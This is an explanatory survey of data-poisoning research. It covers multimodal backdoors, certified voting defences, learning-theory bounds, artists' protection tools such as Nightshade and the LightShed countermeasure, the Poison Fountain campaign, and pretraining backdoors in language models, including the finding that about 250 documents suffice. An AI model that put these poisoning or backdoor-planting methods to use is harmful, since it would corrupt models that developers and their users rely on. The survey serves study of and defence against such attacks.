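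Since 2024, researchers have applied these methods to models that take in images and produce text. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) survey several such attacks in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. *Shadowcast* (2024) resembles feature collision on a larger scale. It brings the model's internal representation of one concept close to that of another, so that the model describes pictures of the first as if they showed the second, even without a trigger. In *BadSem* (2025), the trigger is a mismatch between an image and its text, such as a wrong colour, so there is no particular visual pattern to detect. *BadVision* (2025) targets the image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. The poisoned encoder represents any triggered picture as one the attacker has chosen, and the language model then describes the chosen picture.

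## Guarantees for a single prediction, 2020 to 2026

A targeted attacker poisons training data to change one particular prediction, which he picks in advance, and is indifferent to the model's average error. Hanneke and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data to get the decision he wants. Since 2020, researchers have worked out what can still be guaranteed about each of a learner's predictions under such attacks.

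### A vote among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave the first such guarantee against an attacker who can add or remove arbitrary training examples. Their defence has three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts. The rule looks only at the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder as the number of the part.
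2. A separate model trains on each part.
3. Every model votes on each new input, and the most common answer wins.

Adding or removing an example changes only one part, so it can change only one vote. Training has to be repeatable, because otherwise an unchanged part might produce a different model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random seeds.

Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph: 160 say "dog", 60 say "cat" and the rest are split among other answers. The most that one poisoned example can do is turn a "dog" vote into a "cat" vote, which cuts the lead of 100 by two. After 49 changes "dog" still wins by at least 111 to 109. A fiftieth can produce a tie, and a fixed order of the classes decides ties. In general, if the winner c has $n_c$ votes, the prediction survives

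$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\,(n_{c'} + t_{c'})}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions or removals, where $t_{c'}$ is 1 if the rival c′ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. This number is the prediction's certified radius. For the photograph it is 50 or 49, depending on the tie-break. Replacing an example counts as one removal and one addition, so the photograph survives only about 25 replacements.

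The guarantee does not depend on what the poison looks like or how much the attacker knows. A developer can also calculate the radius from the poisoned data alone, whereas the bound of Steinhardt and colleagues required the clean data. If the attacker made no more changes than the radius allows, the clean data would have given the same answer. The certificate does not ensure that the answer is correct, since all 160 models can be wrong.

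*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the defence also covers backdoors. The models vote on the input with the trigger in it, and the radius applies to that vote. This helps only if models trained on clean data would classify that input correctly.

### The cost in accuracy

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images and German traffic signs. The median radius is the number of additions or removals at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified. The training times are for a single graphics processor and equal the reported time per model multiplied by the number of models.

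| Data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None | 5 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
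| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

With k models the radius cannot exceed k/2, so large radii need many models, and each model then has less data to learn from. Digits are easy enough to classify that 50 images per model are enough. On CIFAR-10, 250 models get 200 images each and are right only about a third of the time. Going from 50 models to 250 raised the maximum possible radius from 25 to 125 but lowered the median radius from 9 to 5.

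Much less accuracy is lost if the attacker can only change labels. The images are then trustworthy, so all the models can share features learned from the whole unlabelled training set, and each uses only the labels in its own part. In this version, 1,000 models reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a median radius of 392 label changes.

A prediction needs a lead of about 500 votes to withstand 250 added documents, the number that sufficed to plant a backdoor in language models. That lead requires at least 500 models if they all agree, and 1,250 if their votes split in the same proportions as in the dog example. Using this many models is feasible for classifying digits. For a language model trained on 260 billion tokens, dividing the data into 500 parts would leave each model 520 million tokens, and every answer would require running all 500 models.

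Some data are too sparse to split into even a modest number of parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies voting to models that classify items partly by the links between them. When the links were divided among more than about 30 models, the vote did worse than a network that ignored links. When both links and labels might be poisoned, the limit was about 10 parts, which was too few to certify much against even one poisoned label or link.

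Voting may still help against attacks too large for it to certify against. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested it on a small language model trained on preference data, which are judgments about which of two answers is better. An existing attack manipulated 10% of these data so that the model would bring up a chosen subject. Against a single model, the attack succeeded between 9% and 47% of the time, depending on the subject and on how randomly the model picked its words. When 20 models voted on each word, it succeeded at most 3% of the time. Voting among 20 models can certify against at most ten changes, far fewer than the attacker made, so this protection was only observed against one attack, which was not designed to beat voting.

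### Larger radii from the same data

Levine and Feizi's certificate assumes that each poisoned example switches a model's vote away from the leading class. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) weakens this assumption. Its method splits the data into kd smaller parts and trains kd models, giving each part to d of them. Each model still trains on 1/k of the data on average. A poisoned example now reaches d models, but the defender knows which ones and how they vote, so the certificate can rule out any further gain for the attacker from those that already vote for the runner-up.

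In the dog example, 64% of the models vote for the leader and 24% for the runner-up. If every group of d models were split in the same way, each poisoned example would shrink the lead by 1.4/250 of the total vote instead of 2/250, and the prediction would stay the same after up to 71 changes instead of 50. Real groups are split less evenly, and with k = 250 and d = 16, the guarantee improved for about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, by 3.2 changes on average. The share of images both correct and certified against 50 changes rose from 13.55% to 15.79%, but Wang and colleagues had to train 4,000 models instead of 250 to achieve this.

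Another family of defences trains each model on a random sample of the data. Its certificates have a small probability of being wrong and, according to Wang and colleagues, are also weaker. Against ten poisoned examples, they covered less than 40% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 46% for the fixed split.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction requires at least n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. A vote among N/n models, each trained on n examples, comes within a constant factor of this limit. If the conjecture is right, defenses can tolerate much more poison only by using models that learn from fewer examples.

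### Exact certificates

A certificate can also be too cautious because it allows for a single poisoned example that may flip a model's vote, without examining the model itself. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) examine each model for attackers who can only change labels. They calculate how many label changes it takes to move each model's vote to each other class, then find the combination with the fewest changes that overturns the ensemble's prediction.

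Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, the leader wins ties, and an attacker must change 20 labels to flip any one model's vote. The older certificate assumes that a single label change can flip a vote, so it guarantees the prediction against only three changes. But the attacker must flip four votes, which takes 80 changes, so the prediction survives 79. On CIFAR-10, ten models certified with this count withstood up to 26.5% more label changes, at the median, than 1,000 models under the older certificate. Splitting the training data among so many models had partly compensated for the older certificate's pessimistic assumption.

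The per-model counts are exact only for networks of infinite width, because training such a network is equivalent to a simpler method whose response to the labels can be calculated. For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues can give only looser bounds.

Sosnin and colleagues get exact answers for ordinary training, without a vote, but only for very small models. Each poisoned dataset their solver finds is a real attack, so the worst case is at least that bad. A relaxed version of the problem gives an upper limit on the damage any attack can do, and the answer is exact when the two values match. The models had a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training examples. On one dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour what the worst attack was for up to five changed labels, but it could give only an upper limit for six or more. That limit was still an improvement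 on earlier methods, which bound each training step separately and guaranteed 0% accuracy on the same problems. The results hold for one fixed starting point and one order of the data.

### How much error a targeted attacker can force

A developer cannot know in advance from these certificates how many predictions will have a useful radius, but can get at least a rough idea from learning theory. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, proved that any class that is PAC-learnable from clean data remains learnable under targeted attack if the poisoned share of the data tends to zero as the training set grows.

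If the attacker cannot predict the learner's random choices, the learner can protect itself by training on a small random sample and discarding the rest. With a million examples, of which 100 are poisoned, a sample of 100 has at most a 1% chance of containing any poison. As the training set grows and the poisoned share shrinks, the learner can take larger samples at lower risk. Against an attacker who does know the random choices, Gao and colleagues use a vote like Levine and Feizi's, which also provides certificates.

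The sampling method fails when the poisoned share of the training data stays constant as the training set grows. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a sample of 100 examples contains one poisoned example on average, however large the full training set is. Gao and colleagues proved that for flat boundaries no other method can guarantee an arbitrarily small error in this case either.

Hanneke and colleagues then worked out how much error an attacker can cause by replacing a constant share η of the training examples. If some rule in the class is perfect, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension. An example shows where the factor d comes from. Suppose there are ten rare inputs, each with a probability just under 0.1%, and the rules in the class can label those ten in every possible way but label all other inputs identically. In 100,000 examples, each rare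 input appears about 100 times. An attacker with a budget of 0.1% can replace 100 examples, which is usually enough to remove every copy of one rare input, so the learner has to guess its label.

An untargeted attacker has to choose one of the ten and can cause an error of about 0.05%. A targeted attacker waits to see which input comes up for testing and removes that one, so all ten are at risk and the error is about 0.5%.

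A rough argument shows why voting keeps the error near this level. Suppose the attacker can replace 1,000 of a million examples, and the learner splits the data by position into 4,000 parts of 250, training one model on each. The attacker can affect at most a quarter of the models, so a prediction can go wrong only if at least another quarter would have been wrong without the attack. If a model trained on m clean examples has an error of d/m, which is 4% for d = 10 and m = 250, this can happen on at most 16% of inputs. Since dη is 1% here, the constant in "of order dη" can be large.

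Hanneke and colleagues reach the optimal order with a deterministic learner. It certifies a radius of about ηn for all but a fraction of order dη of the inputs, where n is the size of the training set. Like a vote, it may produce a rule from outside the class. For flat boundaries in d dimensions, they also give a method that returns a single flat boundary, with a guarantee of order d³η. When d = 10 and η = 0.1%, d³η equals 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

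### When no rule is perfect

The situation is worse if even the best rule in the class makes mistakes. The simplest case is a single input whose label is the result of a coin toss. The learner sees 10,000 past tosses and predicts the next one. The attacker knows how the next toss will land and may change 1% of the past results.

Suppose the coin is fair and the learner predicts whichever side has come up more often. Without an attack, it is wrong half the time, and no learner can do better. But the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by only 50 or so, and the attacker can shift it by 100, which makes the learner wrong about 98% of the time.

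Other deterministic learners do no better. A learner that predicts well for heavily biased coins must switch from tails to heads at some intermediate bias, and an attacker can choose a coin with a bias near that value. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to at least twice the error of the best rule. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) describes the same result as an error close to 1. The two descriptions agree for a nearly fair coin, because the best rule's error is then close to 1/2.

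A learner can limit the damage by switching its prediction gradually. Suppose it predicts heads with a probability that rises linearly from 0 when 45% of the tosses are heads to 1 when 55% are. Changing 1% of the tosses then moves that probability by ten percentage points, so the attacker can raise the error on a fair coin from 50% to about 60%. A wider range would weaken the attack further, but the learner would err more often on coins that are slightly biased. The best compromise is a range of width about √η, which leaves an excess error of about √η.

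With d such inputs, the attacker can use the whole budget on the one being predicted, where poisoned examples then make up a share of about dη. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the optimal excess error over the best rule is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. Their learner picks a rule at random from the class, strongly favouring rules that make few mistakes on the training set.

It makes no difference whether the attacker sees the learner's random bits. The coin learner could first draw a random threshold between 45% and 55%, then predict heads whenever the share of heads is above it. An attacker who knows the threshold can still change the prediction only if the share falls within one percentage point of it, and for a fair coin that gives the same ten extra points of error. The attacker cannot choose a coin to match the threshold, because in this model the distribution is fixed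 before the learner draws the threshold.

For d = 10 and η = 0.1%, with a perfect rule, the untargeted error is of order η, or 0.1%, and the targeted error is of order dη, or 1%. Without a perfect rule, a targeted attacker can add an error of order √(dη), or 10 percentage points. These figures leave out constants, and the last also leaves out logarithmic factors, so they are not predictions for any real system. Because of the square root, reducing the excess error tenfold without a perfect rule requires reducing the poisoned share a hundredfold.

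### Attackers who must label correctly

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who knows the test input and can add any number of correctly labeled training examples. It studies what share of test inputs the attacker can make the learner misclassify. That share can depend entirely on how the learner chooses among rules that fit the data equally well.

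Suppose each rule labels one interval of the line from 0 to 100 positive and everything else negative. In truth nothing is positive, and the honest examples are negatives at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. One learner picks the longest interval that contains no negative example. The ten gaps are equally long, so it wrongly labels one of them positive and has an error of 10%. An attacker who wants 34 classed as positive adds a correctly labelled negative example in the middle of every gap except the one from 30 to 40. That gap is now the longest, so the learner labels it positive. The overall error is still 10%, but the attacker can choose where it falls, so every input outside the training set is at risk.

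Another learner picks the shortest interval that fits, or no interval if the data contain no positives. With these data it is right everywhere, and adding correctly labelled examples cannot change that. If there is a real interval, the learner's guess lies inside it, and more correctly labelled positives can only extend the guess towards the real interval. So the attacker cannot cause any mistake that the learner would not have made anyway.

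No such safe choice exists for flat boundaries in two or more dimensions. Blum and colleagues proved that no learner can keep the share of attackable inputs small if the data may come arbitrarily close to the boundary. A guaranteed gap between the classes makes learning possible, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Support vector machines need exponentially many examples even if the gap is wide and the attacker adds only one example.

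These results depend on the attacker being able to add any number of examples. If the attacker can add at most t, a learner needs on the order of dt/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, to keep the attackable share below ε. For d = 10, t = 250 and ε = 1%, that is 250,000 examples. The poisoned share η is then 0.1% and dη is again 1%, so in the worst case, correct labels on the added examples help the learner little.

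Correctly labelled additions can do some harm even if the attacker does not know the test input. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an adversary who sees n clean examples and then adds others with true labels. On clean data, the best learners have an expected error of order d/n, where d is the VC dimension of the class. One of these learners, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, relies on every example being equally likely to have been the test case. By adding n examples, the adversary can raise its error to 25%, even when d = 1.

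Learners that vote among models trained on large subsets of the data lose much less accuracy. A constant number of additions can raise their error to the order of (d/n) log(n/d), where the logarithm is about 7 for d = 10 and n = 10,000. Any learner that picks a rule from the class that fits all the data has error of at most this order, however many examples the adversary adds, because the added examples are correctly labeled and the correct rule always fits them. Larsen and colleagues could not determine whether some other learner avoids this loss.

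## Data owners who poison their own work, 2021 to 2026

Some hostile suppliers of training data own the data they supply. Since 2021, researchers have built tools that let people alter their own pictures before posting them, so that anyone who trains on the pictures without permission gains little or even ends up with a worse model. These owners control their own files, but not the rest of the training set or the training itself. They also get only one attempt with each picture, because they can't change the copies that others have downloaded, while a developer can keep trying new countermeasures on those copies.

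### Images that leave a network nothing to learn

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, protect images with "error-minimising noise", a faint pattern that makes an image's correct label as easy as possible to predict. The owner designs it with a network of their own by solving

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

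Here $f_\theta$ is the owner's network, ℓ is its loss on one image, $\delta_i$ is the noise added to image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, and ε limits the size of the noise. In most of the experiments, no pixel changes by more than 8 out of 255.

Noise that makes training easier can sabotage it, because a network learns from its errors. With the usual loss, if the network gives an image's correct label a probability of 60%, the image pushes up that label's score with a strength of 0.4. If the noise raises the probability to 99%, the strength falls to 0.01. The network has then learned to recognise the noise, and it learns little about the object from the image.

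The noise can differ from image to image, or all images of a class can share one pattern. With a shared pattern, the network can read the label off the pattern and ignore the bird or the ship. It then fails on new photographs, which have no pattern. (This is a backdoor in reverse, since the damage comes from the pattern's absence.)

When Huang and colleagues protected all of CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from about 95% to 19.9% with individual noise and 16.4% with shared patterns, compared with 10% for guessing. On 100 classes of ImageNet, shared patterns cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.5% to 2.7%. Noise designed on ResNet-18 also worked against three other architectures, though VGG11 still reached 29% on CIFAR-10 with individual noise.

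These figures apply when every training image is protected. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when only some images were protected, each with its own noise.

| Share of images protected | Accuracy, trained on all images | Accuracy, trained on unprotected images only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
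| 100% | 19.9% | – |

Even with 80% of the images protected, the network did slightly better than if the developer had thrown those images away. Adding the noise is therefore more like withdrawing the images than sabotaging the network. This can still keep the network from learning a class if one owner supplies all of its images. When Huang and colleagues protected only the birds, the network misclassified most test birds and did about as well as before on everything else.

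The same method was also tested on faces, by adding noise to the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a training set. The trained network recognised those 50 in 16% of clean test photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. But many face-recognition systems check whether two photographs show the same person, and the network still did this well for the protected people because it had learned to compare faces from everyone else's photographs. The noise prevented this only when everyone in the training set was protected, so a person who protects only their own photographs can still be matched to a reference photograph.

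Developers can also train in ways that weaken the noise. Ordinary data augmentation raised accuracy on the fully protected CIFAR-10 to at most 58.5%. Adversarial training, which trains on images changed slightly to raise the loss as much as possible, raised it to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) counters this with noise that keeps the loss low even after those changes. The owner's optimization problem then has three levels instead of two, with the developer's worst-case change innermost.

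### Attaching the wrong picture to a word

After image generators appeared in 2022, an artist named Van Deun asked a laboratory at the University of Chicago whether Fawkes, its tool for protecting photographs of faces, would work on her art, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*. It would not, and the laboratory later built two tools for artists, Glaze and Nightshade.

Glaze protects an artist's style from someone who fine-tunes their own copy of a generator on 10 to 20 of the artist's pictures, if most of those pictures are protected. It is much less effective against a company training a generator on hundreds of millions of images. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) addresses that case with pictures designed to make the generator attach the wrong image to a word, so that a request for a dog produces a cat.

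An attack can work with few poisoned images because most words are rare in the training data. Shan and colleagues counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public set of 600 million captioned images. "Dog" applied to about 0.1% of the images, and more than 92% of the nouns each applied to less than 0.04%. The poisoned images only have to outweigh the clean images for the targeted word and closely related words.

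The simplest attack puts captions about dogs on pictures of cats. Shan and colleagues tested it on an image generator that they trained from scratch on a million images. An average of 2,260 unpoisoned images related to each targeted word. Adding 500 mislabelled pictures made the generator fail on the targeted word 77% of the time, according to an automatic classifier, and adding 1,000 made it fail 92% of the time. But a developer can easily find such pictures by checking whether captions match images.

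Nightshade avoids the mismatch by feature collision, giving a real picture of a dog the features of a cat. It also increases the effect of each poisoned picture. Unpoisoned pictures of dogs vary a great deal, so their effects on the model partly cancel out, while the poisoned pictures all resemble very typical cats and push the model in the same direction. About 100 poisoned pictures had a strong effect on all four generators tested, and 200 made the generators fail more than 84% of the time. When the owner designed the pictures using a different generator from the developer's, 200 still made the developer's generator fail at least 72% of the time.

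Three of those four generators were well-known public models, including Stable Diffusion XL, which Shan and colleagues updated on 100,000 new images rather than retraining from scratch. If "dog" is as common in that update as in LAION-Aesthetic, it applies to only about 100 honest images, the same number as the poisoned ones. The experiment is realistic for a company that regularly updates an existing model on a modest amount of new data. For a model trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues found that the number of poisoned images needed stays at about 2% of the number of related honest ones. That comes to 45 images for the small generator. The public models had originally learned each word from an average of 986,000 related images, and 2% of that is nearly 20,000.

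Unlike the 250-document backdoors of Souly and colleagues, Nightshade becomes harder to carry out as the amount of clean data grows, because the web has many clean pictures of subjects such as dogs.

The damage also spreads to related words. After an attack on one word with 100 poisoned pictures, Stable Diffusion XL failed 76% of the time on the most closely related words, such as "puppy" for "dog", but only 5% of the time on distant words, which is within a clean model's normal error rate. When 250 words were attacked at once, the model's pictures became noticeably worse even for prompts that nobody had targeted, though this took 25,000 poisoned pictures, a fifth of all the images in the update.

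### Detecting and cleaning protected images

Shan and colleagues tested several defences that a developer might use. Discarding the images with the highest loss removed 47% of the poisoned images and 10% of the clean ones, but the remaining 159 of the 300 poisoned images were still enough for the attack to work. Checking captions against images caught 89% of the crudely mislabelled images, but again only 47% of Nightshade's. Replacing every caption with a machine-written one barely helped, because the captioning model usually described the altered image of a dog as a dog.

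They also argued that a developer who detected the pictures would have to leave them out of training, which is what the artist wanted. That argument fails if the developer can clean the pictures instead, and *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) showed how. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed trains a neural network to suppress a picture's content and reconstruct only the pattern that the protection tool added. If the reconstruction has enough variety to suggest a real pattern, LightShed flags the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern. The method relies on these patterns being more regular than the pictures themselves.

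According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed detected pictures protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed the protection. Foerster and colleagues trained it on publicly available examples of protected pictures. Developers can download any tool that artists can, and use it to make as many examples as they like. By mid-2025, LightShed's project page listed 8.8 million downloads of Glaze and Nightshade, so many pictures may carry a protection that no longer works. The researchers say they want to encourage better tools, and they share their code only on request and for research.

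LightShed has to learn each type of protection from examples, and it does not work on all of them. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that LightShed failed to remove the protection of Mist, another tool against style copying. But a developer may not need a specialised tool. In the same paper's user study, people compared LightShed's results with those of GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. They judged GPT-4o's images a better match for the intended concept in at least 87% of pairs, and less noisy in all pairs.

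Shan and colleagues told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publication, but they report no reply. OpenAI responded to the wider complaint about copied styles in 2025, after users posted large numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. It said it would block some requests for the styles of living artists. This limits what users can ask for but does not restrict what the company trains on.

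### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, aims to damage language models rather than protect anybody's work. It supplies computer code containing logic errors and other bugs, and asks website owners to feed it to the crawlers that collect training data. The campaign regards machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and says it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as quoted in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). An anonymous source told *The Register*, which first reported the campaign, that its members work for major American AI companies.

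Landymore gives no evidence that the material has changed any model, and notes that AI companies might be able to filter it out. The campaign would also have to supply a noticeable fraction of all the code that developers collect, if faulty code behaves at all like Nightshade's pictures. Supporters of poisoning often cite the 250 documents as proof that a small group can do great damage, as three Monash University academics do in an essay in Stuff (2026). But those documents taught models to respond to a trigger, and the experiment did not show that so few could make a model worse in general.

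Some false claims have reached AI products, but neither of the following cases shows that volunteers have poisoned a deployed model. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a group got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first. Google's chatbot repeated it within 24 hours. Despite Schneier's title, that is far too fast for the page to have gone through training. The chatbot almost certainly found the page through a live web search, and the DuckDuckGo summary probably picked up its false claim the same way. Deleting a page can correct an answer that came from a search, but it would not undo the page's effect on a model already trained on it.

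### Protest, protection or sabotage

The Monash academics compare data poisoning to workers' sabotage in labour disputes, and argue that it can be justified as civil disobedience if AI companies violate people's rights with the state's approval. Thomson, writing about artists, likewise prefers to see it as a response to an intrusion on their moral rights rather than as a technical nuisance. Shan and colleagues argue more practically that poisoning gives companies a reason to respect artists' requests that crawlers stay away, since companies don't have to comply and artists can't check whether they do.

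The main objection to this poisoning is that it harms other people. The Monash academics concede that users trust AI systems too much, so a poisoned model may mislead them instead of driving them away. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* adds that the big commercial models are probably the hardest to poison, since their developers filter the data heavily. Systems for hospitals or banks often learn from narrower data with fewer checks, so poison could do more damage there. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that such methods count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content.

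The legal position is unsettled too. The Monash academics think that American or British computer-misuse laws might apply to people who poison data. In *Envenenar la IA*, Segre asks whether an artist would be liable if a model trained on altered pictures harmed somebody else. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers, requiring high-risk systems to withstand attempts to manipulate their training data.

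The objection that poisoning harms third parties is much stronger against some of these methods than others. Error-minimising noise mostly keeps a model from learning from the owner's own images, which is hard to fault if the owner was entitled to withhold them. Nightshade is meant to corrupt a model's output for a particular word, which affects everyone who uses the model, including people who have never copied an artist. Poison Fountain's whole purpose is to do damage, and the faulty code may reach programmers who had no say in how the model was trained.

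## Poisoning the pretraining of language models, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders have their best chance of supplying data to a language model during pretraining, because developers cannot read all the web text they collect. Early work assumed that an attacker needs to supply a fixed share of this text. If so, collecting more text gives some protection, because the attacker has to supply more too.

### Four attacks at a share of 0.1%

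Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison in the pretraining data still affects the finished chatbot. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They then turned each model into an assistant through post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers. The attacker could add documents to the pretraining corpus but did not know the model's design and had no control over post-training.

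The table shows what remained of four attacks after post-training, each with 0.1% of the corpus poisoned.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | The model writes gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in reply to up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction | The model repeats its prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
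| Belief manipulation | The model favours one product, or one false fact, in a comparison | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |
| Jailbreaking | The model complies with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |

Models with the denial-of-service backdoor wrote normally when the trigger was absent. Belief manipulation has no trigger, so it can affect everyone who asks about the subject.

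Jailbreaking was the only attack that did not measurably survive. The trigger still had an effect, but the models often responded with incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern. They contrast this result with a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors survived safety training. Hubinger's team, however, had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning an already pretrained model.

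Zhang and colleagues then reduced the share of poisoned training data in the denial-of-service attack. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% was still clearly effective after post-training. But all their models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the share and the amount of poison always fell together, and the experiment could not show which mattered.

In a 2025 medical study, Alber and colleagues used the same low share of poisoned data but aimed for a less conspicuous effect than gibberish. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. The researchers also built a check that compares a model's answers with a database of biomedical facts. It caught 91.9% of the unsafe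 answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

### From 100 to 500 documents

To distinguish the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus, Souly and colleagues kept the number fixed while the corpus grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the best ratio for a given amount of computing. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice as many tokens, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model and corpus size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus and trained three models with each number, for a total of 72.

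The backdoor again made the model switch to gibberish, a behavior chosen because researchers can measure it during pretraining. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability that a language model assigns to the average token, so it is high for text that is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had noticeably degraded by that point.

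The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 and with 500. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. With 500, the backdoor appeared at nearly the same stage of training in all the models. A model halfway through its corpus has been trained on half of the poisoned documents, whatever the corpus size, so this timing is further evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters.

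The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. In the largest corpus, that is one token in about 620,000, with roughly a billion tokens of clean text between one poisoned document and the next.

The earlier results of Zhang and colleagues are compatible with this. Their attack was clearly effective at 0.001% of 100 billion tokens (a million tokens), but not at the next share down (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues found a threshold between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. The comparison is approximate because the teams wrote different kinds of documents and Zhang's team measured the effect after post-training.

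To get 250 documents into a training corpus, an attacker would have to place many more on the web, because most web text is never included. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates the chance of inclusion at 0.13% for the route it studied. At that rate, the attack would take about 190,000 attempts.

### Changing the mixture

Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. They resumed pretraining from one of these copies and planted a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many examples in a batch were poisoned and how often a poisoned batch came up. The backdoor's success rate still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

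Each poisoned example was less effective when many were put in the same batch. A model updates its parameters once per batch, and Souly and colleagues suspect it needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour. This effect should matter little in practice, since a few documents scattered through a web corpus will rarely be in the same batch.

The amount of clean text that came before the poison made no difference either. In another test, they fed fully poisoned batches to three copies of Pythia that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches. At the same learning rate (the size of each update), four poisoned batches were enough for all three to learn the backdoor well.

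Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor, but slowly. How fast it faded depended on how the poison had been mixed into the training data, even among models where the attack initially succeeded almost every time. Souly and colleagues had too few such runs to explain why.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

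The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to the GPT-3.5 Turbo results implies that going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would require about five more poisoned ones, though they warn that many other formulas would fit the same data. Reducing the learning rate by a factor of 16 had a much larger effect, raising the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the Llama backdoor's success rate close to zero.

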